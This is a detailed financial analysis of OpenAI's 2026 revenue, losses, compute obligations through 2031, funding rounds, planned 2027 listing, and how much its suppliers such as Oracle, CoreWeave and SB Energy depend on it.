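A stronger argument is that the second quarter was an unusually poor starting point. Measured from the first quarter instead, OpenAI's revenue rose by $4.3 billion and its adjusted costs rose by $8.2 billion, or about $1.90 for each extra dollar of revenue. Over those two quarters, the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell by only 13 cents.

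Higher revenue hasn't reduced the expected loss for the year either. After the first quarter, Zitron applied OpenAI's margin to its $30 billion revenue goal and estimated an adjusted loss of more than $36.6 billion for 2026. OpenAI now expects about $35 billion of revenue. If the fourth quarter's adjusted loss only equals the third's, the year's total will be about $39 billion.

The favourable reading fits the third quarter well, but it depends on revenue growth that has since stopped. If revenue stays at $12.5 billion a quarter (a $50 billion annual pace) and adjusted costs keep rising by $4.1 billion a quarter, the adjusted loss will be $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, or $1.00 per dollar of revenue. It will then rise to about $16.6 billion, or $1.33 per dollar, in the first quarter of 2027.

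## Can revenue grow fast enough to cover the compute bill by 2030?

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% a year until 2031 to cover its known compute agreements and its other costs. Its revenue has grown much faster than that so far, although its revenue pace has been flat since September. In its own plan, OpenAI includes more compute than those agreements cover and assumes that revenue will grow by almost 80% a year to 2030.

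### OpenAI's forecast

In the July 2026 presentation that the Financial Times obtained, OpenAI forecast revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* gives a total of about $840 billion in forecast revenue for the five years from 2026 to 2030. Over the same period, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash and spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure.

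| 2026 to 2030 | $bn |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue from customers | 840 |
| Cash burn, which investors and lenders must cover | 278 |
| Total cash to spend | 1,118 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 856 |
| Left for all other costs | 262 |

If all these figures cover the same years and count the same things, outside money would pay for at most $278 billion of the compute. Customers would have to pay for the other $578 billion, plus $262 billion for staff, marketing, Microsoft's share of revenue and everything else. But if the $856 billion includes some of the partner-financed construction that Stan describes, customers would have less to cover by 2030 and probably more afterwards, when OpenAI pays rent on the finished buildings.

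Neither account of the presentation gives revenue for the years in between. If revenue grew at a steady rate after 2027, a five-year total of $840 billion would mean about $90 billion in 2027, $140 billion in 2028 and $220 billion in 2029.

OpenAI now expects more than that in 2027. The newest forecast, in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (1 December), is for cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Dina reports that OpenAI also expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

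To triple revenue to $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to grow faster than it did in 2026. If it starts the year at its recent pace of $50 billion, sales would have to rise by about 11% a month, reaching a pace of about $175 billion in December. The pace rose by about 8% a month on average over the first eleven months of 2026. If OpenAI had reached its target of $70 billion by the end of 2026, 6% a month would have been enough.

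Missing the revenue forecast would also raise the cash burn. Revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply about $145 billion of cash spending in 2027, compared with about $80 billion in 2026. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI couldn't cut any spending, it would burn $75 billion. Serving costs averaged 61 cents per dollar of sales in early 2026. If OpenAI saved that much on each dollar of lost sales, it would burn about $54 billion.

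OpenAI's expected break-even year is less clear than it was. In February OpenAI forecast that 2030 would be its first year of positive cash flow, with a surplus of $39 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. In August 张贝贝's *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, still gave 2029 or 2030 as the earliest break-even date in OpenAI's internal forecasts. The July total is hard to reconcile with a large surplus in 2030. The December forecast puts cash burn at $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined, so if the five-year total is still $278 billion, OpenAI must burn $193 billion over the last three years. A $39 billion surplus in 2030 would then require it to burn $116 billion a year in 2028 and 2029, nearly three times the figure for 2027. A smaller surplus, or none until after 2030, seems more likely.

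### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI has usually brought in more revenue and burned much more cash than it forecast. The table combines yearly figures from The Decoder with the later forecasts. The five-year totals in the first three rows are sums of those yearly figures, and the February figure for 2030 revenue is the sum of that month's forecasts by product.

| Date of forecast | Revenue in 2026 ($bn) | Revenue in 2030 ($bn) | Cash burn in 2026 ($bn) | Cash burn in 2027 ($bn) | Total burn, 2026 to 2030 ($bn) | First year without burn |
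| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | – | – | 8 | 20 | surplus of 14 | 2029 |
| Autumn 2025 | – | – | 17 | 35 | 69 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | 30 | about 283 | 25 | 57 | 179 | 2030 |
| May 2026 | – | – | – | – | 305 | – |
| July 2026 | 36 | 350 | – | – | 278 | – |
| December 2026 | 35 | – | 45 | 40 | – | – |

Sceptics of the revenue forecasts have been wrong so far. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called a forecast of $129 billion for 2029 "fantasy" because it needed revenue to double every year for five years. Doubling from $3.7 billion in 2024 would have meant $7.4 billion in 2025 and $14.8 billion in 2026. OpenAI booked $13.07 billion in 2025 and expects about $35 billion in 2026, which puts it more than a year ahead of that schedule. From there, it would need to grow 54% a year to reach $129 billion in 2029.

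OpenAI has also brought its targets forward. Internal documents from 2024 projected $100 billion in revenue in 2029, and in late 2025 Altman said the company could reach that figure in 2027, according to The Daily Upside. The December forecast also uses the 2027 date.

The forecasts of losses and cash burn have been much less accurate. OpenAI once expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. It lost twice that in the first nine months, even excluding stock-based compensation. Its forecast of cash burn for 2026 has risen from $8 billion to $17 billion, then $25 billion and now $45 billion. The last increase came when the year was about three-quarters over.

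OpenAI did less well against its 2025 forecasts than one account suggests. The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a source who said that OpenAI beat both its targets for the year, with revenue of $13 billion against a projected $10 billion and spending of $8 billion against a target of $9 billion. The $8 billion is cash burn, since total costs were $34 billion. The $9 billion target matches the forecast from autumn 2025, when most of the year had passed. Early in 2025, OpenAI had expected to burn $7 billion, $1 billion less than it did. But the revenue target seems to be an old one, because The Decoder reports that OpenAI beat its latest revenue forecast by only $100 million.

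OpenAI's revenue and burn have tended to exceed its forecasts together. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029* that when OpenAI raised its burn forecast in 2025, ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than projected, but computing costs were set to rise even faster. The newest forecast continues this pattern. Since February, OpenAI has raised its expected revenue for 2026 and 2027 combined from $92 billion to $140 billion, and its expected burn from $82 billion to $85 billion. It therefore plans to spend all of the extra $48 billion in revenue and another $3 billion.

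This record makes the forecast of $40 billion of burn in 2027 doubtful even if revenue does triple. The burn would have to fall by $5 billion in a year when OpenAI's compute purchases are due to rise steeply. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's cash burn was about half its adjusted operating loss, but the $45 billion of burn forecast for the whole year is higher than the adjusted loss of about $39 billion that its results so far suggest. The higher burn is mainly due to compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*).

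### How fast revenue has to grow

A company can work out the growth it needs from its present revenue, its target and the number of years between them:

g = (target revenue / present revenue)^(1/years) − 1

Bernstein expects the bill for OpenAI's disclosed compute agreements to peak at $184 billion in 2031. Revenue would have to grow 4.6-fold from $40 billion in 2026 to match that bill, or about 36% a year for five years.

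Revenue that only matched the compute bill would leave nothing for staff, marketing or other costs. If compute takes 60% of revenue, OpenAI needs about $307 billion in revenue to cover the $184 billion bill ($184 billion / 0.6). Revenue would have to grow 7.7-fold, or 50% a year. The 60% share is an assumption. OpenAI's July plan is slightly more optimistic, with other costs at 31% of revenue over the five years, which would leave 69% for compute.

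| Requirement in 2031 | Revenue needed ($bn) | Yearly growth from $40bn | Yearly growth from $35bn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the compute bill | 184 | 36% | 39% |
| Cover all costs, with compute at 69% of revenue | 267 | 46% | 50% |
| Cover all costs, with compute at 60% of revenue | 307 | 50% | 54% |

The $40 billion here is the revenue OpenAI booked in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. It is a little high as a starting point, since OpenAI will probably book about $35 billion for the year. The pace reported in August was also $40 billion but is less reliable. Dina reports that a person with knowledge of that figure later told The Information that it included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, so the August figure is less likely to have been purely net revenue.

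A growth rate between two dates doesn't show what happens in the years between them, which are the problem for OpenAI. The next table compares three growth rates with a possible payment schedule. Only the total through 2030 and the 2031 bill come from Bernstein. The amounts for 2027 to 2030 are invented, and are the same ones used earlier for deliveries that run to plan.

| Year | Compute bill ($bn) | Revenue at 25% growth ($bn) | Revenue at 36% growth ($bn) | Revenue at 50% growth ($bn) |
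| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 100 | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| 2028 | 135 | 63 | 74 | 90 |
| 2029 | 155 | 78 | 100 | 136 |
| 2030 | 174 | 98 | 136 | 204 |
| 2031 | 184 | 122 | 184 | 307 |
| Total | 748 | 410 | 547 | 797 |

If OpenAI's revenue grows 25% a year, it will triple to $122 billion by 2031, $62 billion less than that year's compute bill. Over the five years, revenue would fall about $338 billion short of compute costs alone. If compute took 60% of revenue, covering all of OpenAI's costs in 2031 would require $185 billion more revenue than the projected $122 billion.

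If revenue grows 50% a year, OpenAI's compute bill alone would exceed its revenue until 2030. The shortfalls from 2027 through 2029 would total about $104 billion, though the early ones would be smaller if data centres open late. In 2030 revenue would exceed the compute bill by only $30 billion, which is probably less than OpenAI's other costs, so the company would break even in 2031 at the earliest.

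Growth of 50% a year looks easier for OpenAI in the near term than later, because the same percentage means adding more revenue each year. Revenue grew by about 250% in 2025 and will grow by about 170% in 2026. To reach $60 billion in 2027, OpenAI would need sales to rise by only about 3% a month from the present pace. But it is adding about $22 billion of revenue in 2026, and in the 50% case it would have to add more than $100 billion in 2031 alone.

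OpenAI's own forecast is far more demanding. Revenue would have to grow 78% a year to go from $35 billion to $350 billion in four years. If it does triple in 2027, it would then have to grow 49% a year for the next three years.

Outside analysts have been more cautious than OpenAI. PitchBook concluded in 2026 that the company needs the $38 billion cap on Microsoft's share of its revenue to break even on cash before its infrastructure obligations peak. It expects payments to reach the cap around 2028. With the cap, OpenAI may break even in time, but PitchBook warns that the terms after 2030 are undisclosed. If Microsoft were again entitled to 20% of revenue in 2031, it would receive about $61 billion in the 50% growth case, or half of the money OpenAI would have left after compute.

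HSBC was less hopeful in November 2025, finding that OpenAI would still need new capital after 2030 even if it did unusually well at turning users into subscribers and selling advertising, according to Fortune. Revenue has since grown quickly, but OpenAI's compute plans have grown too.

### Where the revenue would come from

The February forecast is the latest with a public breakdown by product. For 2030 OpenAI expected about $150 billion from consumers, $70 billion from business versions of ChatGPT, $47.5 billion from companies that pay to use its models in their own software, and $15 billion from hardware and other new products. The total in the July forecast is $67 billion higher.

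Consumers were meant to supply more than half of revenue in 2030, but businesses supply more than half now and have driven much of the growth in 2026. In July, business revenue rose by 32% in a month, according to 张贝贝, while OpenAI's total revenue pace rose by about 20%. If businesses supplied half of revenue before that rise, everything else grew by about 8%.

OpenAI's consumer forecast depends on having many more users and earning more from each. The company now has 1.2 billion weekly users and aims for 2.75 billion by 2030. With that many users, consumer revenue of $150 billion would be about $55 a year per weekly user. Consumers now bring in roughly $25 billion a year, or $21 per weekly user. Reaching $150 billion would therefore take 2.3 times as many users and 2.6 times as much revenue per user.

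Subscriptions alone are unlikely to cover the compute bill by 2030. The main ChatGPT subscription has cost $20 a month since February 2023 and remains the most popular paid plan, though OpenAI also sells one at $8 and others at $100 to $200. If ChatGPT had 2.75 billion users in 2030 and 8.5% of them still paid, at an average of $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in about $56 billion a year. To reach $150 billion, OpenAI would have to find another $94 billion by persuading more people to pay, charging them more or selling advertising.

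HSBC estimated that raising the share of ChatGPT users who pay from 10% to 20% could add $194 billion of revenue. But the share was only 8.5% in the third quarter, and many of the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying have had years to subscribe.

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were earning revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year, Landymore reports. That is less than $1 a year for each user who doesn't pay. To supply the missing $94 billion in the example, adverts would have to earn about $37 a year from each of 2.5 billion people. The advertising business is less than a year old, so its present size is a poor guide to how large it could become, but the consumer forecast depends on it becoming one of the company's largest products.

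Business growth has come largely from agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Demand has risen for both Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks, according to 鲍. An agent can run a model many times to finish one task, so a customer who pays by use can spend far more on agents than on a chatbot. The February forecast for the two business lines totals $117.5 billion in 2030. Reaching that from the current pace of just over $25 billion would require growth of a little under 50% a year, which is slower than the consumer forecast requires.

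OpenAI is still building the sales force it needs for this growth. In August it replaced its chief revenue officer for the second time in less than a year. It has also set up a joint venture called DeployCo and bought Tomoro, whose engineers work on site with customers. Businesses were supposed to supply most of the growth to a $70 billion revenue pace by the end of 2026, but that business growth had not appeared by the end of November.

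### Price cuts and competition

At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of two models for businesses, GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Just to keep revenue from each model the same, customers have to use 25% more of Terra and five times as much of Luna.

The effect on profit depends on what the model costs to run. A model that sold for $1.00 per unit of use and cost 61 cents to run, in line with OpenAI's average in early 2026, would earn 39 cents per unit before other costs.

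| | Before | After a 20% cut | After an 80% cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per unit | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Gross profit per unit at the old running cost | $0.39 | $0.19 | −$0.41 |
| Running cost that keeps the margin at 39% | $0.61 | $0.49 | $0.12 |

If running costs had stayed the same, usage would have to double after the smaller price cut to earn the same gross profit, and OpenAI would lose money on every sale after the larger one. OpenAI presumably had cheaper ways to run these models before it cut their prices, and 张贝贝 attributes the cuts to greater efficiency. Running costs for AI models have fallen fast in the past. But a company that passes all its savings on to customers doesn't improve its margin, and OpenAI assumes in its forecast that margins will improve. In February it expected gross margins of 52% to 67% in the coming years, after dropping an earlier goal of 70%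 by 2029.

Competition limits how much of its savings OpenAI can keep. Some of that competition comes from open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run. Several cloud companies can offer the same model, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. OpenAI can charge more only for work that these models do noticeably worse.

Google and Microsoft can bundle AI models with their cloud services, which makes switching expensive for customers. Anthropic has won customers in closely regulated industries such as finance and law. It also had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨, so it could sustain a price war for longer without raising new money.

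### Does more compute bring in more revenue?

OpenAI argues that it has to spend first because it can't sell services it has no computers to run. A large data centre takes years to build, so a company that waits for customers before ordering one will have to turn customers away. Training better models also takes compute before those models bring in any revenue. If OpenAI holds back, a competitor with more compute may release a better model and take its customers.

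There is good evidence that too little compute has cost OpenAI money. The Decoder reports that demand for OpenAI's products exceeded the company's expectations in 2025, and that it had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices. Its gross margin that year was 33% by its own adjusted measure, against a target of 46%. The audited accounts show 43%, so the two measures must treat some costs differently. Ordering more compute earlier would have raised profits that year.

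But most of the planned compute spending is for training models rather than serving customers. In February OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion, or about two-thirds, on training. It planned to spend $65 billion on training in 2027, more than the $62 billion it expected to earn from all its customers that year. Demand from today's customers justifies the compute needed to serve them, but training pays off only if it produces models that people will pay more for or that keep them from leaving.

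Comparing revenue with compute spending gives a rough test of the link. The table takes compute spending for 2025 and 2026 from Brockman's testimony.

| Period | Compute spending ($bn) | Revenue ($bn) | Revenue per $1 of compute in the same period | Revenue in the following year per $1 of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 13.1 | $0.78 | $2.10 |
| 2026 | 50 | 35 | $0.70 | $2.10 if OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is right |
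| 2027 to 2030, July plan | about 806 | about 805 | $1.00 | – |

Each dollar spent on compute brought in slightly less same-year revenue in 2026 than in 2025. The July plan requires that figure to rise to an average of $1.00 over the next four years, while prices are falling.

Comparing compute spending with the next year's revenue is fairer to OpenAI, because training takes time to pay off. On that basis, each dollar spent on compute in 2025 was followed by $2.10 of revenue in 2026. The $105 billion forecast for 2027 would be the same return on three times as much spending. If revenue stays at its present pace of $50 billion, the return will fall to $1.00.

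OpenAI's spending sped up in the second half of 2026, but its revenue pace stopped rising after September. The Journal's sources partly blamed a poorly received model. Compute makes a better model possible but doesn't guarantee one, so more spending may not bring more revenue. New capacity may also take longer than two months to bring in sales, so the recent stall is weak evidence about the long run.

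Anthropic's third-quarter results are a stronger objection, because the company earned more than OpenAI while spending less. A customer who wants the best coding agent will pay whichever company makes it, even if another has more chips. Total spending on AI could therefore grow as fast as OpenAI expects, and OpenAI could still earn too little to pay for its share of the compute.

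## How is the shortfall paid for, and who bears the risk?

OpenAI covers its shortfall mainly by selling new shares, and most of the money it raised in 2026 came from its own suppliers or their backers. It had between $76 billion and $130 billion at the end of November, depending on how much of that money had arrived. That would pay for roughly two years of its forecast cash burn. If OpenAI runs short, its shareholders lose first. Its suppliers also stand to lose, because they are building data centres for OpenAI that it may not all need.

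### How much money OpenAI has

OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion of assets, almost half of it in cash, according to the audited accounts that Zitron obtained. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. More investors joined, and the round closed on 31 March at $122 billion. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment and $852 billion after it, so they bought about 14% of the company. The press usually quotes the higher valuation.

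Tech Times describes the $122 billion as "committed capital". This means investors have promised the money, but they may pay it in stages or only once the company meets certain conditions. The table estimates what OpenAI would have had at the end of November 2026 if investors had paid the full amount by then.

| | $bn |
| --- | --- |
| Cash at the end of 2025 | 25 |
| March round, if fully paid | +122 |
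| First payments in the November round | +11 |
| Cash burn from January to November, estimated from the $45bn forecast for the year | −40 |
| Buyback of staff shares | −7 |
| Left at the end of November | 111 |

A source familiar with OpenAI's finances gave Forlini a higher figure of $130 billion on the company's balance sheet. The source may have counted investments that OpenAI can sell quickly, since about $25 billion of its assets at the end of 2025 were not cash. OpenAI may also have borrowed since March, when it reportedly had no debt. If the $130 billion is all money in hand and OpenAI hasn't borrowed much, investors must have paid nearly all of the March round. Otherwise the figure probably includes money they have only promised.

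Paying staff in shares can cost cash later, as the buyback in the table shows. In August OpenAI was buying $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元* (2026). Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier staff sales, but this time OpenAI was using its own money. The $7 billion is about equal to the stock-based compensation OpenAI recorded in the first nine months of 2026. Companies normally leave buybacks out of cash burn, so the $45 billion forecast probably doesn't include it.

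How long the money lasts depends on how much cash OpenAI burns. The company expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, and its five-year forecast from July implies an average burn of about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. If revenue only doubles in 2027 instead of tripling, that year's burn could be about $54 billion. For illustration, the last row of the table assumes that $35 billion of the March round is still conditional.

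| Money at the end of November 2026 | Lasts until, with $40bn of burn in 2027 | Lasts until, with $54bn of burn in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $130bn | spring 2029 | early 2029 |
| $111bn | end of 2028 | autumn 2028 |
| $76bn | mid-2028 | spring 2028 |

Starting from the two higher figures, OpenAI has to raise another $108 billion to $127 billion to reach the end of 2030 on its own forecasts. It would need more if revenue fell short of those forecasts, and it can't wait until the money is nearly gone, because investors would then demand a much lower share price.

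Borrowing would be expensive for OpenAI. Dina reports that the company has no credit rating from the major agencies but plans to use the debt markets anyway. Selling shares would dilute existing shareholders, and the lower the valuation, the greater the dilution. Raising $120 billion would mean selling just under 10% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 20% at $600 billion.

### The autumn funding round

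*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened a new round in September, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Demand fell short, and OpenAI cut the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), the lower valuation includes the new money, and some investors reduced their allocations when OpenAI set a deadline at the end of October.

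Investors wired $11 billion on 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Six days later CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On 1 December the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion, and OpenAI had by then given investors more time. The other $4 billion may be money investors have promised but not paid, or CNBC's figure may be wrong. OpenAI had also hoped to sell shares to wealthy individuals, but one financial adviser said no wealthy client had shown interest, according to Faisal.

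The missing $9 billion would pay for less than three months of OpenAI's burn in 2027, so OpenAI can manage without it for now. The difficulty of raising it is more worrying, because it suggests that investors think the price is too high. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion, which is 22 times its own, or about 24 times on a net basis. Investors in OpenAI's round are paying more per dollar of revenue for the company with much larger losses. One investor in both told the Financial Times that the companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another", Dina reports. OpenAI's valuation is 17% below Anthropic's listing price.

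### When a supplier is also an investor

Nvidia's original plan shows how a supplier can finance its own sales. Under its 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested the $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI brought 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use. If the stages were equal, Nvidia would have bought $10 billion of OpenAI shares for each gigawatt. OpenAI could have used that money to pay rent to the cloud company running the systems, which could have used the rent to pay Nvidia for the chips. At the prices estimated for the Ohio campus, a gigawatt of Nvidia equipment costs $19 billion to $25 billion, so Nvidia's investment would have covered 40% to 53% of the cost.

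Suppose a chip maker buys $10 million of shares in a customer, and the customer spends the $10 million on chips that cost $4 million to make. The chip maker records $10 million of revenue and $6 million of gross profit, as it would for any other sale. But its cash has fallen by $4 million, whereas a sale to a customer with its own money would have raised it by $6 million. In effect, the chip maker has swapped chips for shares, which may turn out to be a better deal than cash if the customer does well, but would leave it with nothing for its chips if the customer fails.

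Nvidia never completed its plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. It warned in a securities filing that there was "no assurance" of a final agreement, and in December 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said its $500 billion forecast of data-centre bookings didn't include the OpenAI deal. Talks stalled in January, Tech Times reports. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. The $30 billion stake Nvidia bought instead doesn't depend on how many Nvidia systems OpenAI installs. OpenAI can therefore spend the money on anything, although it agreed at the same time to use more Nvidia equipment.

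In February, Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The two companies also announced a partnership that raised OpenAI's agreements with Amazon by about $100 billion, going by Bernstein's total, so Amazon's investment could pay for half of that increase. SoftBank put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round and backs SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's Ohio campus. It was also a customer, paying OpenAI $867 million in 2025, nearly 7% of OpenAI's revenue that year.

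These three companies promised 90% of the March round. Nvidia and Amazon together promised $80 billion, almost as much as the $85 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 and 2027.

Cape Fear Advisors argues that such arrangements are common in industries where companies have to build before they can earn. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and they often know the business better than a bank does. Nvidia's caution over its sales forecast is also evidence against the idea that it was presenting its own money as customer demand. OpenAI also has real customers, who will pay it about $35 billion this year. Very little of that can come from OpenAI's investors unless their purchases from the company have grown enormously since 2025.

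The opposing argument is that a supplier's sales normally show how much customers are willing and able to pay, but sales to OpenAI partly show how much its suppliers are willing to invest. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, $15 billion more than its revenue. Without money from suppliers, it would have had to find other investors or buy less compute. OpenAI has had trouble raising $20 billion this autumn, which suggests that other investors would not easily have replaced the $80 billion from suppliers, though they might have been more willing to invest at March's lower valuation.

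Both arguments are partly right. The deals are ordinary in form, but they are so large that OpenAI's orders are a poor measure of demand from its own customers. They also concentrate risk. Amazon and Nvidia both supply OpenAI and own shares in it, so if it struggled, they would lose sales while their stakes lost value. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent in Ohio, more than three times its stake in the company.

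### The plan to list in 2027

A stock market listing is the most obvious way to raise the rest of the money. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for one, but said it "may be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Many investors still expected it to list in the autumn.

Valuation was a major reason for waiting. Dina (2026) reported later in June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. According to 金融界, his advisers offered him a choice between waiting until 2027 and listing in 2026 at a lower price, and he rejected anything below $1 trillion. Bankers had also warned that small investors might not want the shares, because SpaceX's had fallen sharply after its listing.

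On 19 August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Brockman was slightly more cautious on 4 November, telling a Wall Street Journal conference that he believed OpenAI would be ready in 2027. Asked whether it could list that year, he said yes (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Kitson also reports that OpenAI wanted the autumn funding partly as a cushion in case the listing was delayed. By December the plan was to list in the first half of 2027.

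Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman sent staff a memo on 3 December telling them to put near-term revenue ahead of measures such as weekly users, because OpenAI would face more scrutiny of its business figures as a public company. Brockman also asked them to plan over six months instead of two years, since "two years is an eternity in AI". If he is right, OpenAI is taking a large risk by signing compute contracts that last five to 20 years.

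The Information expected OpenAI's listing to raise tens of billions of dollars, 金融界 reports. Anthropic's raised more than $100 billion. Raising that much would cover most or all of the $108 billion to $127 billion that OpenAI still needs, but raising $40 billion would cover only about a third. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly. A listing below that value would leave everyone who bought shares in November with a loss on paper. The prospectus would show how much of the March round investors have paid, how much OpenAI has borrowed and how its contracts limit its ability to cut spending.

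### Which suppliers depend most on OpenAI

Oracle has the most to lose among the large suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that it had $664 billion of contracted sales at the end of August, almost ten times its revenue of $67.4 billion in the year to May. OpenAI's contract of about $300 billion would be 45% of those contracted sales. The contract averages $60 billion a year, which would nearly double Oracle's revenue. If OpenAI took only half of the compute, Oracle would lose $30 billion a year of expected sales, equal to 45% of its revenue in the year to May.

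How much that would hurt Oracle depends on what it has already built and how it paid for it. Suppose a cloud company borrows $50 billion at 6% to build a data centre, which it expects to rent to one customer for $65 billion over five years. If the customer arrives a year late, the company pays $3 billion of interest with no rent coming in, and its chips depreciate for a year. If the customer takes only half the space, it pays $32.5 billion over the five years, which is less than the $50 billion the company borrowed, so the company has to find another tenant quickly. Oracle carries less of this risk when customers supply their own chips or prepay for them, though OpenAI may not be one of those customers.

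CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is much smaller, at up to $22.4 billion. But CoreWeave's main business is renting out AI computers, so it has little other income to rely on if demand for them drops. It has other large customers, including Meta, which has signed one contract worth about four times CoreWeave's revenue in its last full year. Having these customers helps if OpenAI loses business to other AI companies, but not if all the AI companies cut back together.

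SB Energy depends on OpenAI more than either of them does. The Ohio campus makes up about nine-tenths of its contracted capacity, and its $439 billion backlog is more than 2,000 times its 2025 revenue of $213.5 million. In September it postponed its own share sale because investors didn't accept the $50 billion valuation it wanted, according to a press report that Cape Fear Advisors cites. SB Energy has built little so far, so it would lose less if OpenAI withdrew now than in 2030.

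Microsoft and Amazon can absorb larger losses. OpenAI brought in about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losing that revenue would be painful, but Microsoft could use many of the same computers for other cloud customers. Microsoft already gives OpenAI a kind of short-term loan by letting it pay later. If OpenAI put off one more quarter's bill, it would keep about $10 billion, enough to cover three months of its planned cash burn in 2027. Amazon's agreements with OpenAI total about $138 billion, or roughly $17 billion a year if they last eight years, which is small relative to Amazon's retail and cloud sales. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI is probably the larger risk.

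Outsiders can't measure most of this exposure directly. American accounting rules require a company to report any customer that provides at least 10% of a year's revenue, but they have no similar test for multi-year contracts. OpenAI could therefore account for nearly half of Oracle's future sales without Oracle having to report it as a major customer until the data centres open.

### What investors believed on 8 October

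Share prices show how much investors think the suppliers depend on OpenAI. On 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion, not $70 billion, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 5.5%, AMD's and Broadcom's 4% each and Nvidia's 2.9% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August.

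The two suppliers that fell most, CoreWeave and Oracle, are among the most dependent on OpenAI's orders, so the report probably caused much of their fall. But it can't explain all of the declines, because the market had opened lower before the report came out, and Intel, which isn't one of OpenAI's main suppliers, fell 5.3%.

The falls in the suppliers' share prices are weak evidence that OpenAI might fail to pay. The $20 billion difference came from counting partner sales gross, so the report didn't change how much money OpenAI had. No contract had changed either. Cape Fear Advisors searched the documents that seven of the affected companies filed on 8 and 9 October and found no mention of OpenAI. Investors had believed that demand was growing faster than it was, and they lowered their estimates of what the suppliers would sell. An investor who expected OpenAI to pay every bill but sign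 fewer new contracts would have sold the same shares. The prices of the suppliers' bonds would be better evidence of the risk of default, because a bondholder loses money mainly when a borrower can't pay.

The 4 December news hurt the suppliers more because it concerned a real slowdown in OpenAI's sales. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% that day and Nvidia's fell 8%, Forlini reports, though Nvidia's fall also came a day after a difficult Senate hearing for Huang.

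### Ways out short of default

OpenAI could reduce its bills in several ways without defaulting. The easiest is delay, which may happen even if no one asks for it, because OpenAI pays for many sites only when they open. A one-year delay could cut its compute spending through 2030 by $124 billion, about as much as it still has to raise, though lost sales would reduce the saving.

OpenAI successfully renegotiated two deals in 2026. In February Nvidia replaced its $100 billion plan with a smaller investment that had fewer conditions, and in April Microsoft accepted a cap on its share of OpenAI's revenue. But neither deal reduced a firm order for compute. Nvidia and Microsoft also own shares in OpenAI, which gives them a reason to keep it financially healthy. Oracle was not among the investors that OpenAI named in February, so it may bargain harder.

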